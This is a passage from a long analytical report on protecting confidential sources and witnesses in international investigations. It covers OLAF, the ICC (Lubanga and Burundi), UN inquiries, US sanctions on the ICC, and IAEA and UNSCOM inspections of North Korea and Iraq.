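Someone who met the investigators in a Budapest café could have been recorded without knowing it, though Panyi and Pethő do not report that the agency identified anybody who had spoken to OLAF. The people the investigators met stayed in Hungary when the investigators flew back to Brussels after a few days. OLAF normally has to tell the national authorities about an on-the-spot check in advance, so a security service with a contact in the office OLAF notifies would know when to expect the investigators.

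### The file that OLAF sends to a state

OLAF must keep its investigations confidential but must also share them with national authorities. The EU text requires professional secrecy for everything OLAF obtains in investigations inside the EU's institutions. For investigations outside them, it refers to other "relevant provisions" of law. It also applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report fraud against the EU budget.

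The directive protects people who report what they learned through their work, so it would cover the training company's employee. The authority that receives a report may not disclose the person's identity without their explicit consent to anyone except the staff authorised to handle the report. The same rule covers any information from which someone could deduce who the person is. If the rule applied to the laboratory in the example, it would cover the reference to the director's order as well as the source's name.

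An exception applies when EU or national law requires disclosure for an investigation by national authorities or for court proceedings, including to protect the rights of the accused. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The authority must warn the source beforehand and explain its reasons in writing, unless doing so would jeopardise the investigation or proceedings. A source could therefore rely on a promise of confidentiality and later learn that it no longer holds.

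While an investigation outside the EU institutions is under way, OLAF "may" give the national authorities information so that they can act in time. But when the investigation ends, it must send them its report, its recommendations and any relevant documents. If it finds possible crimes inside an EU institution, it must pass the information to the judicial authorities of the state concerned. A report to the EPPO must include any available information about victims, suspects and other people involved.

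These duties are subject to the confidentiality rules, so OLAF can leave out the source's name, but it cannot easily leave out the evidence. A prosecutor needs to know how OLAF learned about the folder, and may need a witness to explain what the drafts mean. If the source is the only person who can explain them, OLAF has to choose between a weaker file and one that exposes the source. It can often avoid this choice by finding documents that prove the same thing, which is a good reason to treat a confidential report as a lead rather than as evidence.

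Once the file leaves OLAF, confidentiality depends on the people who receive it. The regulation requires OLAF to tell an informant when it closes an investigation, with some exceptions, but not when it sends the file to a government. In the Elios case, OLAF sent the file to a government whose intelligence agency had allegedly been following the investigators.

EU law prohibits employers from retaliating against people who make such reports, and an employer who dismisses one of them must prove that the report was not the reason. But the source has to enforce these rules in a national court. They give real protection to someone whose employer overcharged the EU, and less to someone whose report embarrassed the government, particularly if the government has influence over the courts.

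### The search for Hans Martin Tillack's source

National police can use a file from OLAF to look for a source as well as a fraudster. Belgian police did so in 2004, after OLAF itself filed a complaint to find out who on the EU's staff had leaked its documents. *Case of Tillack v. Belgium* (2007), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes these events. The court hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU body.

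Hans Martin Tillack covered the EU from Brussels for the German magazine *Stern*. In February and March 2002 he published two articles, based on confidential OLAF documents, about a European official's allegations of irregularities and OLAF's investigation of them. A rumour spread inside OLAF that he had paid an official 8,000 euros or German marks for the documents. Five days after the second article, OLAF opened an internal investigation to find the leaker, then issued a press release that mentioned a possible payment.

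Tillack complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. In November 2003 the Ombudsman criticised OLAF for alleging bribery without an adequate factual basis. OLAF had claimed that its information came from reliable sources, including members of the European Parliament. The Ombudsman later concluded that those members had probably said no such thing. Another journalist had passed on rumours, and OLAF's Director-General had not checked them with the members.

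OLAF's own investigation failed to find the leaker. In February 2004, less than three months after the Ombudsman's criticism, OLAF sent a complaint and its internal report to prosecutors in Belgium and Germany. Belgium opened a case against persons unknown. On 19 March police searched Tillack's home and office and took away sixteen crates of papers, two boxes of files, two computers, four mobile phones and a metal cabinet. They made no inventory and apparently lost one of the crates for more than seven months.

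The Belgian courts upheld the search. Tillack also went to the EU's courts, where a judge rejected his request to stop OLAF from reading the seized papers. The judge reasoned that OLAF's decision to send the report had no binding legal effect, since the national authorities were free to decide what to do with it, and so the responsibility lay with Belgium. Belgium, however, defended the search in Strasbourg partly by arguing that it had been entitled to trust information from OLAF, a body with a sound reputation that specialised in fighting corruption.

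The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Tillack on 27 November 2007. It found that the search was meant to reveal his source, that the suspicion of bribery rested on "mere rumours", and that no overriding public interest justified the search. Belgium had violated his freedom of expression and had to pay him €10,000 in damages and €30,000 towards his costs. The search had apparently not led to the source, but the court said this made no difference. By then, German prosecutors had closed their case without bringing charges, and Belgium had not charged him either.

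The judgment strengthened protection for journalists in all the states that belong to the Convention, but it is of limited use to someone who reports to OLAF directly, because it protects a journalist's right not to reveal sources. The court ruled against Belgium and could not rule against OLAF, because the EU has not joined the Convention. The judgment also came more than three and a half years after the police had taken the papers. Tillack told the court that potential sources no longer trusted him to keep their names secret, and damages would not have persuaded them to trust him again.

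### What the accused may see

People accused of wrongdoing need to know the evidence against them to answer it, and this can conflict with a promise of confidentiality to a source even when every official behaves properly. OLAF faces this conflict before anyone goes to court. It must send a suspect a summary of the facts and allow at least ten working days for comments before it writes conclusions that name the suspect, though it may postpone this step to keep an investigation confidential. A detailed summary can reveal the source in the same way as the precise request in the laboratory example, and here the reader is the person with the most to gain from identifying the source.

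Since January 2021, a suspect has also been able to ask for OLAF's report if OLAF has recommended judicial action. OLAF forwards the request to everyone who received the report, and they have twelve months to object. If nobody does, OLAF must grant access to the parts about that suspect. The rule preserves the confidentiality rights of whistleblowers and informants, so OLAF can black out their names. But OLAF still has to judge which other details would identify them, and the suspect probably knows the office much better than OLAF does.

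At the ICC, the accused normally learns the names of the prosecution's witnesses before the trial. Until the trial starts, the prosecutor may withhold evidence, or provide a summary, if disclosing it would put a witness or the witness's family in grave danger. The Statute allows this only if it does not make the trial unfair. The prosecutor must also give the defence any evidence that seems to point towards innocence, reduce guilt or cast doubt on the prosecution's case, even if the prosecutor never intends to use it.

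### Why the Lubanga trial stopped

The Court's first trial nearly collapsed because the prosecutor had promised confidentiality to sources whose information might have helped the accused. The accused, Thomas Lubanga, led an armed group in Ituri, in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The prosecutor charged him with recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. His trial was due to start on 23 June 2008.

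Much of what the prosecutor knew about Ituri came from the UN, which had a peacekeeping mission there, and from aid and human rights groups. Armed groups could punish these organizations' staff and local contacts. The prosecutor therefore used Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, which allows him to promise never to disclose a document without the provider's consent. He may promise this only for documents he obtains solely to generate new evidence. For example, if a confidential UN memo named a village where a militia trained children, the prosecutor could send investigators there to find witnesses, and keep the memo out of the trial.

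The prosecutor had accepted documents on these terms routinely rather than in exceptional cases. More than 200 of them, most from the UN, contained information that might have helped Lubanga or that his lawyers needed to prepare his defence. The prosecutor had a duty to disclose the helpful material but had promised not to.

When it is unclear whether evidence must go to the defence, the Statute leaves the decision to the judges. But the UN and the other providers had not agreed to let even the judges read the documents in full. On 13 June the judges halted the case. They held that the prosecutor had misused Article 54(3)(e) and that they could not guarantee a fair trial without assessing the undisclosed evidence. In July they ordered Lubanga's release, but he stayed in detention while the prosecutor appealed.

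In October 2008 the appeal judges agreed that the trial had to stop, but sent the question of the accused's release back to the trial judges. They also held that the Court must respect a confidentiality agreement and cannot order disclosure against the provider's wishes. If a provider refuses, the judges must see whether they can make up for the missing evidence another way, for example by accepting that the fact it would have shown is true. If they can't, the trial may have to end, and the accused might go free because the sources were protected.

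The providers agreed to let the judges see the documents, the judges lifted the halt in November 2008, and the trial opened in January 2009. The judges halted it again in July 2010 because the prosecutor would not obey an order to give the defence the name of an intermediary who had helped him find witnesses. He argued that the intermediary was not yet safe. The appeal judges overturned the second halt, ruling that the trial judges should first have tried fining the prosecutor's staff or imposing other sanctions. The Court convicted Lubanga in March 2012.

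The prosecutor's mistake was partly to rely on so many confidential documents. Investigators can use a few to find evidence they can present in court, but if they depend on hundreds, some are likely to favour the defence. This is less of a problem for investigators whose work ends in a public report or an administrative penalty, because they don't have the same duty to disclose evidence to a defendant. If they hand the case to a criminal prosecutor, however, the full duty applies.

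### Reprisals against people who help the UN

Every year the UN Secretary-General reports on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The latest report, from September 2026, covers cases from 32 states between 1 May 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to a UN News article that allAfrica (2026) republished. Governments and non-state groups carried out the reprisals against people including activists, victims of abuses, journalists, lawyers and trade unionists. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Punished for talking to the UN* lists surveillance, smear campaigns, beatings and a stabbing among the alleged incidents.

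Leaving the country does not necessarily put a source out of reach. According to ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026), one of the main subjects when the Council debated the report on 23 and 24 September was transnational repression, in which governments target their critics abroad. The report also notes the growing use of digital surveillance. Meeting a witness in a neighbouring country may therefore reduce the danger less than investigators hope, and any relatives the witness left at home may still be at risk.

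These figures are a poor measure of how often investigators expose a confidential source. Many activists and lawyers deal with the UN openly, so the government never had to work out who they were. The figures also count states rather than victims, and one state may have a single case while another has dozens. The UN leaves out some cases because publicity might make things worse for the victim, and it never hears of others. Few reprisals would be recorded in a country where everyone is too frightened to talk to the UN. The figures do show that people in many countries suffer for talking to the UN, which any source has to consider before contacting it.

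### The killing of Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán

Investigators can be targets themselves, and the host state may then control the inquiry into what happened to them. Michael Sharp, an American, and Zaida Catalán, a Swede, belonged to the group of experts monitoring UN sanctions on the Democratic Republic of Congo. In March 2017 they were looking into violence in the Kasaï region, where the army was fighting the Kamuina Nsapu militia and investigators had found mass graves.

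On 11 March the two experts met local people in the city of Kananga to plan a trip to a militia area. They left the next day by motorcycle with a Congolese interpreter and three drivers but no armed escort. Gunmen killed both experts that day. UN peacekeepers found their bodies two weeks later. The interpreter and the drivers disappeared.

The government blamed the militia and showed journalists a video of the killing. But Catalán had recorded the planning meeting, and in 2018 a group of news organisations including Swedish Television and *Le Monde* had the recording translated. In it, a local man warned the experts that the journey was dangerous, but their interpreters told them that it was safe. Reporters also found that one of the men who helped arrange the trip had links to Congolese intelligence. The experts had therefore been discussing their plans and contacts in front of someone who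 may have been passing them on. This does not prove that the state ordered the murders, and the government denied any involvement.

The UN could not prosecute anyone. An internal board of inquiry examined the killings in 2017, and the Secretary-General then sent a small team under Robert Petit, a Canadian war crimes prosecutor, to support the Congolese investigation. The team could offer advice and technical help, but Congolese military prosecutors decided whom to question and charge. Swedish prosecutors opened their own case, but they too needed Congo's permission to work there. Congolese officials therefore controlled the evidence, even though agents of their own state were among the possible suspects.

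A military court in Kananga tried the case from June 2017 to January 2022 and sentenced 51 people to death, many in their absence, although Congo was not carrying out executions at the time. Most of the convicted were alleged militia members. An army colonel, Jean de Dieu Mambweni, who had been in contact with the experts before their trip, received ten years for disobeying orders and failing to help people in danger. Human Rights Watch said the trial had not uncovered the full truth. The court did not establish whether anyone more senior than the colonel had been involved.

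## Investigating without the state's help or knowledge

Sharp and Catalán went into Kasaï to find witnesses. If a government refuses to admit investigators, or would punish the people they met, the investigators have to work from outside the country. They can keep their plans from the host state for a while and collect evidence that has already crossed the border, but both approaches make them depend on other governments.

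### The sealed request on Burundi

In April 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, sought a disputed third term. Protests and a failed coup followed, and the security forces were soon accused of killing, torturing and abducting opponents. A year later the ICC's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, began a preliminary examination, a review of whether an investigation was justified. Burundi responded by giving notice that it would leave the Court, with effect from 27 October 2017.

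If neither a state nor the Security Council has referred a situation, the prosecutor needs the judges' permission to investigate. Prosecutors had made earlier requests publicly, but Bensouda filed this one under seal on 5 September 2017 so that only the judges and her office could read it.

The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2017) explains why the judges agreed to the secrecy. Burundi lost no rights, because a state has no right to take part at this stage. Victims do have a right to be heard, but Bensouda argued that the Court's rules let her decide not to notify them. The judges called this reading "legally untenable" and said they had to review her decision. They asked whether notifying victims would endanger the victims, the witnesses or the investigation.

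Bensouda told the judges that the government had tried to target people who might implicate it, both in Burundi and abroad. Officials already knew about the preliminary examination, but she expected them to reassess their options once an investigation became a real prospect. The judges agreed that there was a danger. Multiple sources indicated that the government had intimidated or harmed victims and witnesses, and it had refused entry to a team of UN investigators. The published decision redacts some of the other evidence.

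The judges authorised the investigation on 25 October, again under seal. Bensouda, the prosecutor, would normally have had to notify the member states, including Burundi, straight away, but she asked to wait ten working days. The judges allowed this "exceptional and limited" delay solely so that she could prepare and carry out protective measures. They also criticised her for not doing more during the preliminary examination, when she could already have asked other states to help protect people.

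The decision became public on 9 November, the day after the ten working days ran out. Bensouda's *Request for authorisation of an investigation pursuant to article 15* (ICC, 2017) followed within days, with six of its eight annexes still sealed.

### What the secrecy achieved

The secrecy lasted just over nine weeks, during which the Court could work out whom to warn or move without Burundian officials knowing that an investigation was imminent. The public documents don't show how many people the Court protected, or whether any of them later came to harm, so outsiders can't judge how well this worked.

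The benefit of secrecy was probably limited. Someone in Bujumbura whom the police already suspected of talking to the Court was no safer than before. Secrecy was also unusually practical at this stage because the judges could decide from documents the prosecutor already had, whereas an investigator who needs a file from a Burundian ministry still has to ask the ministry for it.

Burundi had set up three inquiries into the violence of 2015, and the judges also had to assess these without hearing the government's account of them. The government could respond only after the notice. A state then has one month to tell the prosecutor that it is investigating the same crimes.

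A commentary in Giurisprudenza Penale, an Italian criminal law journal, accepts that the Kenyan cases showed how much a prosecution depends on protecting witnesses, but finds the judges' reading of the Statute creative. That criticism is fair, because the Statute does not mention a delay. It says that the prosecutor "shall notify" states and allows her to limit what she tells them. The judges derived the delay from the Court's general duty to protect witnesses. The delay of ten working days did Burundi little harm, but judges could use the same reasoning to justify a much longer one.

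The timing was also contentious, because the judges ruled two days before Burundi's withdrawal took effect. JURIST's *ICC prosecutor authorized to investigate crimes against humanity, war crimes in Burundi* (2017) quotes Bensouda insisting that Burundi still had to cooperate. IOL's *ICC to probe politically motivated crimes in Burundi* reports that Burundi's authorities maintained the Court could no longer open investigations against the country. Seven years later, the Court had not published an arrest warrant from the investigation.

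### Collecting evidence from across the border

UN human rights inquiries seldom hide their existence, but they often have to investigate a country without entering it. Syria, North Korea and Myanmar all refused to let UN inquiries work on their territory.

These inquiries rely mainly on interviews with people who have left the country. The fact-finding mission on Myanmar held 875 in-depth interviews for its 2018 report on the army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and other abuses. Its staff worked in Bangladesh, where more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled, and in four other countries. Survivors can describe who came to the village, what uniforms they wore and what they did, but usually can't say who gave the order. People who have spent months in the same refugee camp may also have absorbed parts of each other's stories, so their matching accounts are weaker evidence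 than matching accounts from people who have never met.

Satellite images can confirm some of what refugees say without relying on anyone's memory. In Myanmar they showed that fire had partly or totally destroyed at least 392 villages, and that some Rohingya settlements had burned while neighbouring villages of other ethnic groups were intact. That pattern is hard to explain by accidental fires. But the images can't show who lit the fires, and they reveal little about what happens inside a prison.

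Leaked documents can help show who was responsible. A Syrian military police photographer, code-named Caesar, smuggled out about 53,000 photographs in 2013, many of them of people who had died in detention. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability, a private organisation, separately got hundreds of thousands of pages of Syrian government documents out of the country. Some contained orders from senior security officials and reports sent back up to them. Such papers can link officials in the capital to what happened in a prison, which a former prisoner rarely can. But they include only what someone managed to carry out, so an order may be missing the later order that cancelled it. Investigators also have to prove that the papers are genuine without access to the archive they came from.

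Companies and other states also hold evidence. Myanmar's officers had used Facebook to spread propaganda, and the fact-finding mission regretted that the company could not give it figures on hate speech in the country. A later UN body, which prepares evidence on Myanmar for trials, asked Facebook for material for about a year before receiving a first batch in 2020. The commission on North Korea used commercial satellite images of prison camps and asked governments for sharper ones but received none. Governments that share intelligence choose what to pass on, which was a familiar difficulty for weapons inspectors in Iraq.

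Sometimes suspects publish the evidence themselves. In August 2017 the ICC issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on videos of executions that had appeared on social media. Analysts can use the buildings and shadows in a video to work out where and when it was filmed. The Court never got custody of al-Werfalli, who was shot dead in Benghazi in 2021.

### How sure an inquiry has to be

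The commission on North Korea, led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, heard more than 80 witnesses and experts at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington. It also held more than 240 confidential interviews. It concluded in February 2014 that the state had committed crimes against humanity.

The commission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds". It needed a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that an incident or pattern of conduct had occurred. The inquiries on Syria and Myanmar used much the same standard.

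ICC judges issue arrest warrants on a similarly worded test, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. So an inquiry can justify looking for a suspect without having enough evidence to convict one. Its standard also suits claims about repeated abuse better than claims about a single act. Dozens of consistent accounts from different years can establish that guards starved prisoners, even if several witnesses have their dates wrong. But one wrong date may be enough to discredit a claim that a particular colonel ordered a particular killing.

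For example, Shin Dong-hyuk, one of Kirby's best-known witnesses, told the commission that he grew up in a North Korean prison camp. In January 2015 he admitted that parts of his story were wrong, including where and when some of his torture had happened. North Korea demanded that the UN discard the whole report. Kirby answered that its conclusions did not depend on one witness. He was right, because the commission had heard many others and had satellite images of the camps. But a criminal case that relied on Shin's testimony would have been badly weakened.

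After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, staff of the UN commission on Syria had a rare chance to check evidence gathered remotely. They entered detention centres in Damascus that the commission had described for years from outside, and the underground isolation cells matched the accounts of survivors and defectors. This is some reason to trust testimony about conditions in detention, but it doesn't show that the commission was equally accurate about who ran each centre or how many people died there. Some records that might have settled those questions had burned or disappeared in the chaos.

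### What an inquiry misses from outside

Refugees are an unrepresentative sample of a population. Most North Koreans who escape come from the provinces near the Chinese border, so investigators hear much less about life elsewhere. People who leave may also have suffered more than their neighbours, but those treated worst may be dead or in prison. Interviews can therefore show that an abuse happened repeatedly, but not how common it was across the country.

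Fear for relatives at home also keeps people silent. Kirby's commission found that most potential witnesses abroad were afraid to testify, even in confidence, for this reason. In October 2014, before Shin corrected his story, North Korea released a video in which his father, whom Shin had believed dead, denied that the family had lived in a political prison camp. Viewers could not tell whether the father was speaking freely, and any other exile with family in North Korea would have understood the risk to their own relatives.

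A state that took no part in an investigation can also complain that nobody heard its side. Myanmar's government spokesman, Zaw Htay, rejected the 2018 findings because his government had never let the mission in. The argument is weak, since the government itself kept the mission out, and inquiries try to answer such complaints by sending the state their questions and findings before publication. But a state's files might show that a commander tried to stop an attack, or that a court punished the soldiers responsible. Investigators who haven't seen the files can't rule this out, so they should be more careful about naming individuals than about describing what happened to a village.

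### Moving witnesses to another country

If a witness is in serious danger and no milder measure will work, the ICC can relocate the person, usually with close family, within the country or abroad. A unit in the Court's registry assesses the danger and makes the arrangements. The prosecutor cannot move people on her own. In the Burundi case, the judges reminded Bensouda that protective measures required the unit's cooperation.

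The unit, however, has no territory, so another government has to admit the family and let them stay, work and send their children to school, perhaps for life. At least a few of that government's officials must know where the family lives, and they have to keep it secret. The Court arranges relocations through voluntary agreements, and most of its member states have not signed one.

The judges found that witnesses were at risk in neighbouring countries as well as in Burundi, so moving someone just across the border might not have been enough to protect them. Many Burundian refugees were in Rwanda, which does not belong to the Court and could refuse to help.

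Relocating witnesses can also weaken their evidence, because a defence lawyer will ask whether they made up their story to secure a new life in a richer country. The best answer is evidence that does not depend on the witness, but this is scarce when the host state controls the records.

### The US sanctions

The Court also needs banks, software and travel documents. The United States has tried to cut it off from all of these, mainly because of its investigations of American forces in Afghanistan and of Israeli leaders. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member of the Court.

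President Donald Trump signed the sanctions order in February 2025, and his administration first used it against Karim Khan, the prosecutor at the time. The Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the Court. Later that year the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. A body that receives confidential reports can lose contact with a source who has no other safe way to write if it loses an email account.

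Washington sanctioned two more International Criminal Court officials on 18 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). By the end of November the total was 13 current and former staff, according to *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026), an Associated Press report on Naharnet.

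The October sanctions go further and bar the whole institution from American financial services, American technology companies and the dollar. They also give US businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*).

The damage has already begun, ahead of the deadline. The Court's Trust Fund for Victims has had to delay a medical services project by more than a year because a partner organisation pulled out over the sanctions. The fund's director asked the Associated Press not to name the project, for fear of attracting more sanctions. When Chad announced that it was leaving the Court, it cited the United States.

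The sanctions also reach groups that supply evidence. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian organisations, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, for helping the ICC investigate Israelis. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026) describes how the groups lost funding, faced banking restrictions and could not pay staff. YouTube took down recorded testimonies, and its spokesperson said that Google, its parent company, was complying with sanctions law. Some American partners ended joint projects. Foreign organisations that US law does not bind may also avoid working with the groups, for fear that the United States will sanction them too.

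The order was aimed at cases about Americans and Israelis, but it also put evidence about the Rohingya at risk. Matthew Smith, an American who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, helps the ICC investigate crimes in Myanmar. He and another advocate sued because the order exposed them to penalties for talking to the prosecutor's office. A judge in Maine protected the two of them in July 2025 and refused to dismiss their case in September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration’s Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026).

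On 23 November 2026 another federal judge extended this protection to all Americans. The government may not punish them for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC, or for sharing information with the three Palestinian groups or Francesca Albanese, a sanctioned UN expert (Hurowitz 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory*). This removes a serious deterrent for American sources and researchers. But the ruling concerns free speech under the US Constitution, so it does little for a Palestinian field worker whose bank has closed their account.

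The Court's members are still deciding how to respond. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five EU states, including Italy, issued a joint statement against the October sanctions. The EU could use its "blocking statute" to forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, a step the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option". Even then, a company might drop the Court and accept an EU penalty rather than lose access to dollars. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch lawmaker, wants central banks to open accounts for the Court. These accounts look like the more dependable way to protect its payments, though they would not replace its American software.

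The US government has also made it harder for people to meet. Jimenez Martinez (2026), in *Governing Under Siege*, points out that many civil society organisations could not have entered the country if the Assembly's 2026 session had stayed in New York. The session in The Hague lasts eight days instead of eleven.

The sanctions on the whole Court are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that diplomats expected the members to decide at the session who might lead talks with Washington, but not which reforms to offer. The United States wants the Court to try only nationals of member states. Under that rule, the Court could not have issued its warrants for Putin and Netanyahu.

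## Inspectors who check governments

UN human rights inquiries often study a government from abroad because nothing obliges it to admit them. Arms inspectors also investigate governments, but they usually work inside the country, either because the government agreed to inspections in a treaty or because it lost a war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors the ban on chemical weapons. The IAEA is much the busier of the two, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

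A government with a secret weapons programme has strong reasons to mislead these inspectors, so they rely on rights of access that it accepted in advance and on intelligence from other governments, rather than on its goodwill. They also need the state to face consequences if it refuses access.

### What the IAEA learned from Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material, which inspectors then measure and count.

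Until 1991 the inspectors looked almost only at what states had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. They discovered this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Time's *Bomb Brigades* describes the inspectors' agency as hoping to avoid a similar embarrassment in North Korea.

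In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, reaffirmed that the agency could ask to inspect places a state had not declared. The agency also began to use more intelligence from governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three kinds of information the agency now compares: what a state reports about itself, what the IAEA collects in the field, and everything else, including news reports and what states volunteer about each other. An engineer's confidential report would belong to the third kind, and would probably arrive through a foreign intelligence service.

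### The samples from Yongbyon

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990, in a single run at an unfinished plant in Yongbyon.

Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and it changes at a known rate afterwards, so plutonium and waste from the same extraction should match. The inspectors' samples did not match, which implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown them. The samples also suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times rather than once.

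In his briefing to the Security Council (IAEA (1993)), Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared the samples to two gloves that don't match, and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. He acknowledged that inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The difference matters because a bomb needs only a few kilograms. Blix also noted that first declarations often contain mistakes, and that North Korea had already cleared up some minor ones.

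The inspectors then looked for the missing waste, which is harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States supplied satellite images of possible storage sites, although Blix publicly attributed the information only to "a third party".

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two places. One plainly had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other contained military equipment and appeared to have only one storey, but images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other images showed workers covering a second suspected waste site with earth. They had removed the road to it and planted trees.

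Nobody in Yongbyon had to risk their life to provide this information. If there had been a human source, the samples would also have helped to protect them, because inspectors who know from their own measurements that waste must exist can explain why they want to see a particular building without mentioning an informant. In the laboratory example, the investigators had no such explanation for requesting the maintenance log.

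Using the images had a drawback for the United States, because other governments learned something about what its satellites could see. North Korea also complained that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency answered that its own findings had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

### The special inspection that never took place

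Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 he requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the agency's routine access to information or places. It was the first such request for an undeclared site.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the rules he relied on. Article 73 of North Korea's safeguards agreement allowed a special inspection if the agency did not have adequate information to do its job. But Article 77 required the agency to consult North Korea first and obtain its agreement to any additional access. If the two sides disagreed, the Board could decide that access was "essential and urgent" and call on North Korea to grant it without delay, but the agreement did not allow inspectors to enter by force.

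North Korea replied that both sites were military. Blix agreed to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets but would not accept that putting military equipment in a building exempted the building from inspection. After seeing the satellite images in a closed session, the Board declared on 25 February that access was essential and urgent. According to an account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the images of the buried waste site persuaded the Board.

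On 10 March North Korea refused to receive inspectors, citing a joint US–South Korean military exercise and its own "state of semi war". Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and reported the country to the Security Council.

The Board found that North Korea had denied access it was obliged to give, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. OLAF had used similar reasoning with the Norwegian companies that could not produce adequate records. An inspectorate can reason this way if the treaty requires the state to demonstrate compliance.

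The finding drew a weak response. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and then claimed a special status under the treaty. In a letter to the United Nations (1994), it said it still allowed limited inspections out of "voluntary goodwill". The IAEA insisted that the whole agreement remained binding, but in December 1993 it reported that safeguards had deteriorated further.

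In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its known plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal postponed the question of North Korea's past plutonium production for years. The freeze lasted until 2002, which was an achievement, but the IAEA never got its samples from the two sites. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

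The experience did not encourage the IAEA to request another special inspection. It did not request one even when Syria refused further visits to a bombed site that the agency believed had been a reactor. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance without a special inspection.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

On paper, Iraq had far less room to refuse. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept an embargo on its oil until it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors from both had the right to go anywhere in Iraq.

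Iraq still hid a great deal. By July 1995 UNSCOM had pressed Iraq into admitting that it had produced biological agents, but Iraq denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam Hussein.

The government acted before it knew what Kamel would say. It accused him of having hidden the programmes from his own leaders and invited UNSCOM's chairman to Baghdad. It then directed the chairman to Kamel's chicken farm, where inspectors collected more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It also disclosed a 1990 plan to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Much of this came out before UN officials interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August, so the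 government's fear of what he knew may have helped them more than anything he told them.

In the interview Kamel said he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons in 1991. The UN kept its notes confidential. American officials later cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq could hide, without mentioning Kamel's claim. The claim became public only weeks before the United States invaded in 2003, and searches after the invasion showed that it was largely right.

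Kamel was too prominent to be an anonymous source. He grew isolated in Jordan, and in February 1996 he accepted Saddam's promise of a pardon and went home. Within three days, gunmen from his own clan killed him and his brother, almost certainly with Saddam's approval. The UN could not have stopped him from returning, but Iraqi scientists knew what had happened to him when inspectors later asked them to talk.

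### When intelligence services used the inspectors

UNSCOM borrowed its experts from governments, and some of those governments gave it intelligence. The United States flew U-2 surveillance aircraft for it. From 1996, UNSCOM teams also listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq moved banned material out of buildings before inspections.

The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons files also helped to protect Saddam. Eavesdropping on it to find the files would therefore also pick up information about his security, which interested governments that wanted to overthrow him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for its own spying. According to *The Washington Post*, US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without UNSCOM's knowledge.

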